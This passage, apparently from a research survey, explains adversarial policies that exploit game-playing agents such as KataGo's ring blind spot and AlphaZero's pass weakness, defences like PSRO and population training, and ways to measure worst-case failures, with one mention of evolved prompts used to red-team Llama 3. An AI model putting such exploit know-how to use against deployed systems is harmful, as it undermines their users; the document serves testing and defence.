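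A few channels respond to rings, and training on rings changes them, but this doesn't show that they contain a faulty count. They might carry the network's general estimate of who is ahead, which would also change across the whole board when a huge group goes from safe to doomed. The mistake may also begin before layer 26, where these channels are. Networks trained on rings start to differ noticeably from the others at around layers 16 to 22, and Wang and colleagues say that the problem may start earlier and have its largest effect in the layer 26 channels.

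The vision transformer uses no convolutions but still lost to cyclic attacks, which is further evidence against convolutions as the cause. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. His broader idea could still be right if transformers learn a different shortcut that also fails on rings, but nobody has shown what that shortcut would be.

Some patterns also seem to be hard for these networks even when they come up often. In a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on which stones are already on the other side. Many Go programs still misread ladders, sometimes even with thousands of visits. KataGo avoids the problem because its developer wrote separate code that reads ladders and gives the network the answer. Nobody wrote such code for rings because nobody knew that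 a player could create them reliably.

### Why search doesn't rescue the network

Search can correct a bad judgement only if it tries the relevant moves, and the network's output guides which moves it tries. In KataGo's search formula, an unvisited move gets an exploration bonus of α · P · √(N − 1), where α scales the bonus, P is the probability the policy head gives the move, and N is the number of visits the search has used. If α is 1, P is 0.0005 and N is 4,096, the bonus is 0.0005 × √4,095, or about 0.032. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that is worth about three percentage points of winning probability.

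The move also starts with a handicap. Since the search has no value estimate for it yet, KataGo uses the average for the current position and subtracts a penalty, which grows as the search covers more of the likely moves. If that penalty were 0.1, the bonus would make up less than a third of it. The bonus would reach 0.1 only after about 40,000 visits. (These numbers illustrate the formula. Wang and colleagues don't report the probabilities that KataGo gave to the moves that would have saved its rings.)

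Trying the move once may not help either. The network evaluates the new position, and if it already rated the ring as safe, saving the ring doesn't look like an improvement. The move's bonus halves after the visit, and the search goes back to moves elsewhere. The search will find the danger only if it follows the attack almost to the capture, along a line in which its own side repeatedly leaves the threat unanswered.

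This can make even a short trap hard to find. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo's decisive mistake came three moves before the capture, so a search that properly considered the ring would need to look only a few moves ahead. KataGo found the right move in none of them with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000, and five with 500,000. In the remaining position, it still chose wrongly with 1 million visits but found the right move with 2.5 million.

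The mistake originates in the network, but search helps explain why the weakness survives even when KataGo has so much computing power. KataGo's policy head also learns to imitate the search, so if the search never tries the saving move, training provides no signal to raise that move's probability.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

A shortage of ring positions in training is the best-supported cause. Adding them improved several networks, and programs that learned in different ways had the same weakness, including one that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games. Human games and self-play both contain few dangerous rings, so the missing positions may matter more than self-play itself. It is much less certain why training on some rings doesn't generalize to the rest. Wu's counting hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

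Networks may misjudge ring positions because self-play gave them too few varied examples, or because of how they represent groups. One could test this by training networks of several designs on a very large and varied set of ring positions with known outcomes, while holding back whole categories, such as all rings whose inner group has a large eye. If every design eventually judged the held-back categories correctly, the original problem was mostly a lack of varied examples. If they learned only the categories in the training set, however many examples they got, the more likely cause would be how they represent groups. A difference between designs would show how much the architecture matters. The test should also include freshly trained adversaries.

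Researchers could follow up on the layer-26 channels with a more direct experiment. They could copy the activations from a position with a broken ring into the network while it evaluates the matching position with a complete ring, and see whether the evaluation becomes correct. Doing this one layer at a time would help locate where the error starts. To test for miscounting specifically, they could build rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties and eyes, and check whether the network's overconfidence changes as repeated counting would predict.

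The simplest test for search is to raise the probability of the saving move by hand, for example from 0.0005 to 0.05, and change nothing else. If KataGo then finds the move with an ordinary number of visits, the search had been exploring too little a move that it could evaluate correctly. If it tries the move many times and still chooses another, the error is in the value head. It is also easy to test for forgetting by repeating the nine rounds of training with a window too short to retain old attacks, then checking whether the early adversaries start winning again.

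## Does training against many opponents make agents harder to exploit?

An agent that trains against copies of itself never faces an opponent with different blind spots. Training against a variety of opponents might expose more of its weaknesses. Researchers have tried this in games smaller than Go, along with methods designed to find an equilibrium directly.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

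1. Play the policies against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table as a small game in which each player's only decision is which policy to use. In the standard version, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, which gives a probability for each policy.
3. Freeze that mixture and train a new policy to beat it.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

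Step 3 is the same task as attacking a frozen victim, so PSRO in effect makes an adversarial attack part of every round.

Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well, shows how this works. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, but paper covers it and wins. The table gives the score of the player on the left.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
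| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the population starts with only rock, paper and scissors. The solution to the first round's payoff table is to play each a third of the time. The best response to this mixture is the well, which beats two of the three and gains an average of a third of a point per game, so PSRO adds it to the population.

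In the second round, the table has all four options. The well scores at least as high as rock against every option and beats rock, so the solution drops rock and plays the other three a third of the time each. Nothing scores above zero against this mixture, so exploitability has fallen from a third of a point to zero and the process can stop.

With exact best responses and a finite number of policies, this process always ends at an equilibrium, because every round either adds a new policy or shows that no improvement exists. But if the training in step 3 had failed to find the well, PSRO would have stopped a round early, with no sign of the problem in its payoff table. Training can easily miss the ring attack in Go in the same way, since Wang's adversary went through several other styles of play before finding it.

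PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that every round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem, and that the number of rounds can be large. The payoff table also grows with the square of the population size in a two-player game.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the war game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of agents with different roles. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make strong, played against themselves and frozen copies of past league members, with extra games against opponents that often beat them.

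Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that none of its members handled well. Neither kind had to play well in general, so both resemble adversarial policies. Exploiters sometimes restarted from a network that imitated human players, which encouraged them to find new weaknesses. The league kept copies of old exploiters, so the main agents had to keep beating them.

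Unlike exact PSRO, the league has not been proven to approach an equilibrium. Its protection depends on which weaknesses the exploiters find. DeepMind also had to train many agents to produce a few strong ones.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a training method that varies both the learner's opponents and the levels they play in. For each opponent in its population, MAESTRO stores the levels where the learner falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. The hardest level against one opponent may be easy against another, so choosing opponents and levels separately can miss the worst combination.

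### How much a larger population helps

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training an agent against a population of opponents makes it harder for new adversaries to exploit. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. The agent and its opponents took turns learning, and each trained for 25 million timesteps. The researchers then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million timesteps.

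In Laser Tag, one of the games tested, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Against agents trained by self-play, the adversaries took the lead after fewer than 15 million timesteps of training on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as long.

Training an agent against a population of opponents took far more computation than attacking it. Training 80 opponents and the agent for 25 million timesteps each takes about 2 billion timesteps in total. The attacker trained for up to 60% as many timesteps as the defender when the defender used self-play, but less than 1.5% as many when it used the population. The defence still has some value, because an attacker may have limited access to the victim or little computing power.

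The results also depend on how long the adversaries train. Adversaries eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while those attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so self-play looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave suspect this came from unstable adversary training, in which case a better attack might reverse the result.

The other game was Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. The researchers couldn't find an adversarial policy in the original game, but they found one after adding a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless signals. Self-play agents reacted to these signals, although an ideal player would ignore them.

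Training against just two opponents largely fixed this. Adversaries then had to train for at least as many timesteps as the victim to gain an advantage, and using 4, 8 or 16 opponents made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the necessary population size may depend on how many broad strategies a game has rather than how many positions. This would help with large games, but two small games are weak evidence for it.

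### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Other methods aim for an equilibrium without building a pool of opponents. They matter most in games with hidden information, such as poker, where a good player has to be unpredictable because opponents soon notice if someone bets heavily only with strong cards.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, is the standard method for solving such games. Regret is how much more a player would have scored by choosing a different action. A player who chooses rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the simplest version, the player adds up these regrets over time and chooses each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. In the next game, the player would choose paper with probability 1/3 and scissors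 with probability 2/3.

CFR does this separately at every information state, which is everything a player knows at one point in the game, such as their own cards and the bets so far. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would lead to that state if the player tried to reach it. This "counterfactual" weighting ensures that reducing regret at each information state reduces it across the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium.

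CFR usually reaches low exploitability faster than fictitious play. Rudolph and colleagues compared exact versions of both in 3-by-3 abrupt dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board without seeing each other's pieces and lose their turn if they choose an occupied cell. On a scale where 1 means losing every game to a best response, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.19 after 512 rounds, compared with 0.03 for basic CFR and 0.0006 for the best CFR variant.

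The largest success was in poker. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a CFR variant to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em so closely that even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes. This result showed that a program can have almost no exploitable weakness in a game people play.

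But the method had to store a strategy for every decision in the game, which is impossible in Go. A Go program would need a neural network to generalize between positions. Neural versions of CFR have had trouble generalizing because the feedback they learn from is either very noisy or covers too few of the relevant positions.

### Regularised learning and DeepNash

Stratego is too large to solve with tabular methods, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned the game by self-play, using a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics. The method changes the rewards to discourage the policy from moving too far from a reference policy, which stops the players from endlessly cycling between strategies. Once the policy stops changing, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

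Magnetic mirror descent, a related method, shows the idea in a single formula. At each update, the new policy π is the one that maximizes:

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

The first term is the expected value of the policy's actions. KL measures how much two policies differ, so the second term penalizes distance from a reference policy ρ, which may choose actions at random. The third penalizes distance from the previous policy. The constants α and η control how strong these penalties are.

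Regularised methods aim to make the latest policy converge, not just the average, so a developer can use the final network directly. The penalty means that the equilibrium of the regularised game isn't quite the equilibrium of the real one, so the method has to weaken the penalty or keep moving the reference. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved a weaker kind of convergence for one such method, in which some policy produced during training, not necessarily the last, approaches the regularised equilibrium.

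DeepMind (2022) described DeepNash's play as very hard to exploit and cited its all-time top-three ranking on a large online Stratego platform. The ranking is weak evidence for this because it measures average results against ordinary opponents. KataGo's average results were even better, yet adversarial policies could still exploit it.

### Testing the methods on games small enough to solve

Rudolph and colleagues compared the exploitability of seven learning algorithms in five games with hidden information. The games were a version of liar's dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They have between 6 and 27 million information states, which is enough to make learning difficult but few enough for a computer to calculate an exact best response in a minute or two.

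The researchers tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, then retested the five best settings with new random seeds. This took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods did best: PPO, a close relative of it, and magnetic mirror descent. PSRO and the neural version of CFR mostly did much worse. Neural fictitious play and DeepNash's algorithm sometimes did nearly as well as the top three, but usually did worse.

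The table compares methods in two of the games. The PSRO columns give the median and the best tenth of the 50 settings. The mirror descent figures come from tests against trained attackers, so the method's true exploitability may be higher.

| Game | PSRO, median | PSRO, best tenth | Magnetic mirror descent | Discounted CFR, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark Hex | 1.00 | 0.75 or less | about 0.20 | 0.001 |
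| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.99 | 0.79 or less | about 0.14 | 0.0004 |

PSRO's poor results don't contradict its guarantee, which requires every best response to be exact. PSRO had a total of ten million steps to train all its best responses. Giving each one more steps made the results worse, presumably because that left time for fewer rounds. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original version of PSRO, and four of their five games are quite similar. They caution that other variants or longer training could change the ranking.

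Policy-gradient methods may have performed poorly in earlier work because the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, was set too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. With proper regularisation, self-play can therefore produce agents that are much less exploitable than commonly thought.

However, even the good methods remained quite exploitable. An exploitability of 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex means that an attacker who plays each side half the time wins about 60% of games. Against the exact solver, the attacker wins barely more than 50%.

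### Stratego in 2025

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used regularised self-play to train the Stratego program Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. They started with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduced both. During a game, another network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program uses those predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

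The researchers tested Ataraxos in a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

This is better evidence than a ranking because Niemeijer had the time and incentive to find an exploit, but it still doesn't measure exploitability. KataGo's users also had plenty of time and apparently never found the ring attack.

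*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained with plain policy-gradient self-play to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so it is stronger than the best people, but a trained adversary might still do much better against it than they did.

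### Defences with a proof

Some researchers have tried to prove that a defence works against any adversarial policy. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, begin by limiting the attacker's control over the opponent. An attacker who hijacks a drone, for example, might control it only some of the time. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

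opponent's policy = (1 − ε) · normal policy + ε · attacker's policy

If ε is 1, this is the usual adversarial policy attack. Liu and colleagues prove that for smaller ε, the victim's expected total reward can change by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

This limit is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. If the attacker has control 1% of the time, the formula allows a change of 200, which rules nothing out. The formula guarantees a loss of no more than 10 only if the attacker has control at most once in every 2,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

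Their defence trains the attacker and victim together, but at different speeds. In one version, the attacker finds a complete best response before each small update to the victim. In a version that needs less computation, both update continually, but the attacker learns much faster. The victim then always trains against something close to its current worst case, so it is less likely to overfit to one outdated attack.

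The proof shows that the victim's average exploitability over the course of training approaches the lowest level possible. It makes several assumptions:

- The policies are tables with a separate probability for every action in every state, not neural networks.
- Play must reach the important states often enough from the starting positions.
- The defender trains with the opponent's normal policy and a chosen value of ε.

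The training time needed grows as a polynomial in the number of states, which is reasonable for a small game but infeasible for Go's 10^170 positions. Greater accuracy also takes more training time. In the version that needs less computation, halving the permitted error requires making the attacker's learning rate 16 times smaller and the victim's 256 times smaller.

The method also worked in experiments outside the proof's assumptions. In a sumo game between simulated robots, new attackers did worse against victims trained at two speeds than against victims trained with self-play, fictitious play or ordinary adversarial training. But these attackers were trained policies, so the results show only that the victims resisted the attacks that training found.

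PATROL, the defence that gave mixed results against bystanders in StarCraft II, also treats robust training as a search for a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium's guarantee helps only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium, and it doesn't cover games with additional players. That may help explain why PATROL did much worse when the researchers changed the number of bystanders and retrained them.

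### What this would take in Go

Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to remove an exploit from a superhuman Go program. Go has too many positions for exact CFR or the table-based defence, and PSRO would need to train a long series of attacks, each using a lot of compute. The original cyclic adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. At that rate, ten best responses would take about 40% more compute than training KataGo did, not counting the victim's own training.

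A developer could save compute by starting each new adversary from an old one, as Tseng and colleagues did. But the resulting population might contain many versions of the ring attack and miss other kinds of attack, such as the gift attack.

If Czempin and Gleave are right that the number of broad strategies matters most, a few very different adversaries might be enough. The nine-round experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because practice against eight ring attacks did not protect the program from the ninth.

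## How can an agent's worst case be measured before someone exploits it?

A computer can calculate exactly how much a frozen agent would lose to its worst possible opponent if the game is small enough. The calculation starts at the end of the game, where the scores are known, and works backwards. It chooses the option with the highest expected score for the opponent at each of the opponent's decisions, and averages over the agent's possible actions at each of the agent's. If some information is hidden, the opponent has to make the same choice in all situations it cannot tell apart.

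The result is a best response. Repeating the calculation for the other side and averaging the two best responses' values gives the agent's exploitability, which is how far it falls short of perfect play. The value of the game cancels out in the average because one side's value is the negative of the other's, so the calculation doesn't require solving the game first.

Calculating an agent's worst case exactly requires covering every situation the agent could reach. According to Timbers and colleagues, this takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, a toy game, and is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^160 and Go has even more, so the calculation is infeasible in both.

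In these games, a developer can only estimate an agent's worst case by building an attacker and measuring how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss, because no legal attacker can do better on average than a best response. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attack can fail either because the agent is robust or because the attacker is bad at finding its weaknesses.

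### A simple attacker for poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested programs from an annual computer poker competition. Its method, local best response, requires knowing how likely the program is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. The attacker starts by treating all hands that don't include its own cards as equally likely, then updates the probabilities after each action the program takes. If the program makes a certain bet 80% of the time when it has a strong hand and 10% of the time when it has a weak one, seeing that bet makes each strong hand eight times as likely as before, relative to each weak one.

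The attacker chooses its own action by looking one step ahead and assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the attacker's chance of winning. Folding scores 0, calling scores w · P − (1 − w) · c, and raising by a further r chips scores:

f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + r) − (1 − w′) · (c + r)]

Here f is the probability that the program folds, and w′ is the attacker's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, calling costs 50, and the attacker wins 40% of the time. Calling is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 chips. If a raise of 100 makes the program fold 30% of the time, and the attacker wins 35% of the remaining hands, raising is worth 10.75 chips. The chance of winning drops from 40% to 35% because the program tends to fold its weaker hands.

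The table shows how much four programs lost to this attacker, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750.

| Program | Attacker can bet in every round | Attacker can bet only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Against the opponents best able to exploit them, all four programs would lose at least four times as much as a program that always folds. Their competition results did not reveal this. In 2016, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches against each other. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although Act1 was harder to exploit.

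The first column shows that a weak attack can make a program look safer than it is. The attacker tends to make large bets before it has learned much about the program's hand. If Lisý and Bowling had tested only that version, both Hyperborean programs would have looked safer than a program that folds every hand. Stopping the attacker from betting in the first two rounds increased its winnings against these programs about eightfold.

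Another program distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips. The attacker lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when limited to those bets, although an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90. The attacker won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

### Training an attacker for any game

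Local best response relies on a poker rule of thumb for valuing a hand. Approximate best response, introduced by Timbers and colleagues, replaces this rule with a trained network and a search that uses the victim's own policy to predict its moves. In games with hidden information, the search first samples the victim's possible cards, weighted by how likely they are given its actions.

They compared both methods in a simplified form of Texas hold'em, against opponents so crude that their exact worst-case loss is known. The table gives losses in big blinds per game, summed over both seats.

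| Opponent | Exact worst case | Local best response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response does well against the opponent that always calls because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. The trained attacker does better against random play, which takes more planning to exploit. Both results are lower bounds, so a developer can run several attacks and keep the highest figure.

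Playing an agent against a strong opponent is a poor substitute for either method. Against a poorly trained agent in Leduc poker, a player very close to a Nash equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but doesn't specifically target its opponent's mistakes.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own copies of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that in Go, the attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. They estimate that with 800 visits the victim was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

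The attack exploited computer scoring, much like the pass attack on KataGo. AlphaZero's network gave passing such a low probability that the search rarely explored it until the end of the game. AlphaZero then rated the pass as a certain win. In one position, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but the pass already had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

The same method failed in chess against a much weaker program. It could exploit AlphaZero when the program had trained for 50,000 updates, but not for 100,000 or more. The chess program probably had plenty of weaknesses, since ordinary opponents could beat it. Even fully trained, it was no match for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, above level 5, and its network alone couldn't beat level 0. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never found a first win to learn from.

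Another limitation is the computation required. Each attack on AlphaZero used 68 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, for about a day. In Leduc poker, approximate best response took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation. The approximate method is therefore worth using only where the exact calculation is impossible.

### What an attack report should state

Because every result of this kind depends on the attacker, a win rate means little without the conditions behind it.

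| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Access to the victim | Local best response needs the victim's action probabilities for every hand, which an ordinary opponent can't get |
| Number of games or queries | An attack that takes a million practice games won't work if the victim's owner limits play |
| Training compute | The total should include any earlier adversaries that the attack started from |
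| Compute while playing | An attacker that searches far more than the victim may simply be the better player |
| The victim's search | The attack on AlphaZero won 90% of games without search but 65% at 800 visits |

The number of test games matters too. An adversary that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers should also report how many training runs they did, because the best of five runs will look better than a typical one.

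A single win rate is less informative than a curve showing how the attacker's win rate against one fixed victim changes with the compute spent on training the attacker. Suppose the attacker reaches a 50% win rate after 10 GPU-days against one program and after 1,000 against another. Both programs are exploitable, but the second took a hundred times as much compute to exploit, a difference that exploitability alone might not show.

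A defence that works should move the curve to the right. When Wang and colleagues retrained their cyclic adversary against a KataGo network trained on ring positions, each gain in win rate took more compute than against networks without that training. They concluded that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much compute to be practical.

A curve that stays at zero is hard to interpret, because the attacker may need a slightly larger budget or may be stuck, as in chess. The cyclic adversary struggled against KataGo with search for most of its training before it improved. A curve that rises and then falls points to a problem with the attacker's training, because an attacker can always return to its best earlier version. The curve should therefore show the best attack found within each budget. Researchers should then test that attack in new games, since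 picking the highest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the win rate.

Some researchers keep the adversary fixed and plot its win rate against the amount of search the victim uses. This measures how well search protects against one existing attack, but not how well an adversary would do if it trained against a victim with that much search.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

An agent can also fail without an opponent, for example when a walking robot starts in an awkward pose. The obvious test is to run it many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. If its failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

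(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3 / p

For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, this means about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. Even an agent that is ten times safer than required, failing once in a million runs, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 300,000.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to be confident that its cars were worth deploying. If it then changed the software, those miles might no longer count.

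### Importance sampling

Testers can save time by running difficult situations more often than they occur in practice, then correcting for this. The method is called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation counts with a weight of p(x) / q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × the sum of p(x) / q(x) over the runs that failed

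Suppose heavy rain affects 1% of a car's trips, and the car fails on one in 1,000 of those trips and never in other weather. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester runs 10,000 simulated trips, half of them in heavy rain, and sees five failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary testing would need around 500,000 trips to see five failures.

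The method works badly when the tester wrongly judges some situations safe. Dry trips are underrepresented in this test, so each has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. A single failure on a dry trip would make the estimate about 20 times as high. If dry failures are possible but none occurs in the test, the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error.

Uesato and colleagues show that the least noisy estimate of an agent's failure rate comes from sampling each situation x in proportion to p(x) · √f(x), where p(x) is the probability that the situation occurs in normal use and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails in it. The tester doesn't know f(x), so in practice they have to predict it.

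### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A network can't learn to predict failures if it has almost no examples of them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was less reliable. Their network predicts failure from the starting situation, how far the agent had got in training, and how random its actions were. The agent had already produced the data while learning, so they didn't need to collect any more.

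They tested the method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The starting situations were track shapes for the car and standing poses for the humanoid. To search for a failure, the method samples 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

The first two rows of the table give the median over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

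| Test | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, to find one failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided search, to find one failure | 5 | 33 |
| Random testing, to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided sampling, to estimate the failure rate | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs to find a failure for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. It cut the humanoid test from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimation of the failure rate improved less, by factors of 14 and 34, because it requires sampling every important kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one.

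A simpler approach is to rerun the situations in which the agent failed during training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent that still failed in other poses. The agent had learned to handle the rerun situations but not the general problem, much as KataGo learned some ring positions but not others.

The researchers also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so using the last version by default would have been a mistake.

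This method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the finished one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work otherwise. The Go results give some reason to doubt this assumption, since the adversary got worse at beating KataGo's weakest checkpoint as it got better at beating the strongest. But starting against weak checkpoints did help the adversary learn. As a safeguard, a tester can run random and guided testing side by side, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

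### Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance

Some failures can't be described by their starting situation alone. Two aircraft may collide because of a series of turns and climbs, each harmless by itself. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) trained an adversary to choose such a series one step at a time.

They tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their course. In one simulation study of 75 million encounters, aircraft came dangerously close in 0.036% of encounters with ACAS X, compared with 0.044% with the older system, TCAS. Averages like these don't show when the system fails. Lee and colleagues wanted to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure, so they rewarded the adversary as follows:

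- a fixed bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between them if they don't
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' movements

The penalty helps the adversary learn from near misses. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a failure, the adversary gets the highest reward for the most likely one. The researchers couldn't see the prototype's internal state, so they let the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the pilots' movements, and used Monte Carlo tree search to find good sequences of seeds.

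The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. The encounters started from positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so this isn't an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. For the other 82, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. One pilot was above the other aircraft when told to climb, but below it by the time the climb began. Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X team while the system was still in development.

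Another version compares a new system with an old one. It runs both through the same random events and rewards the adversary when only the new system fails. A developer can use this to check whether an update has made anything worse.

Researchers have applied the same idea to self-driving cars by training simulated traffic to create dangerous situations. Feng and colleagues published one such method, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it to generate tests. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes these methods as a way to actively expose failures, since real critical events are rare and expensive to collect.

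### Looking for many different mistakes

A search that looks only for the worst failure may keep finding the same one. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method that collects varied failures instead. The researchers tested it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football and learned partly through self-play.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts starting positions by which cell the ball is in. For each cell and each of several reference policies, it stores the position with the highest regret, where the reference policy would outperform TiZero by the largest margin. It repeatedly changes a stored position slightly, measures the regret again, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell. The stored positions form a map of where TiZero plays badly, and the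 examples in Samvelyan's thesis include offside mistakes. He also reports that a related search, which evolves prompts instead of football positions, helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 language models.

When an agent is stronger than any available referee, it may be impossible to say which of its decisions are wrong, but we can still check whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does this for a chess program's evaluations of individual positions and moves. For example, swapping the colours of all the pieces and turning the board round shouldn't change how good the position is for the player to move. If the program's evaluation changes, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

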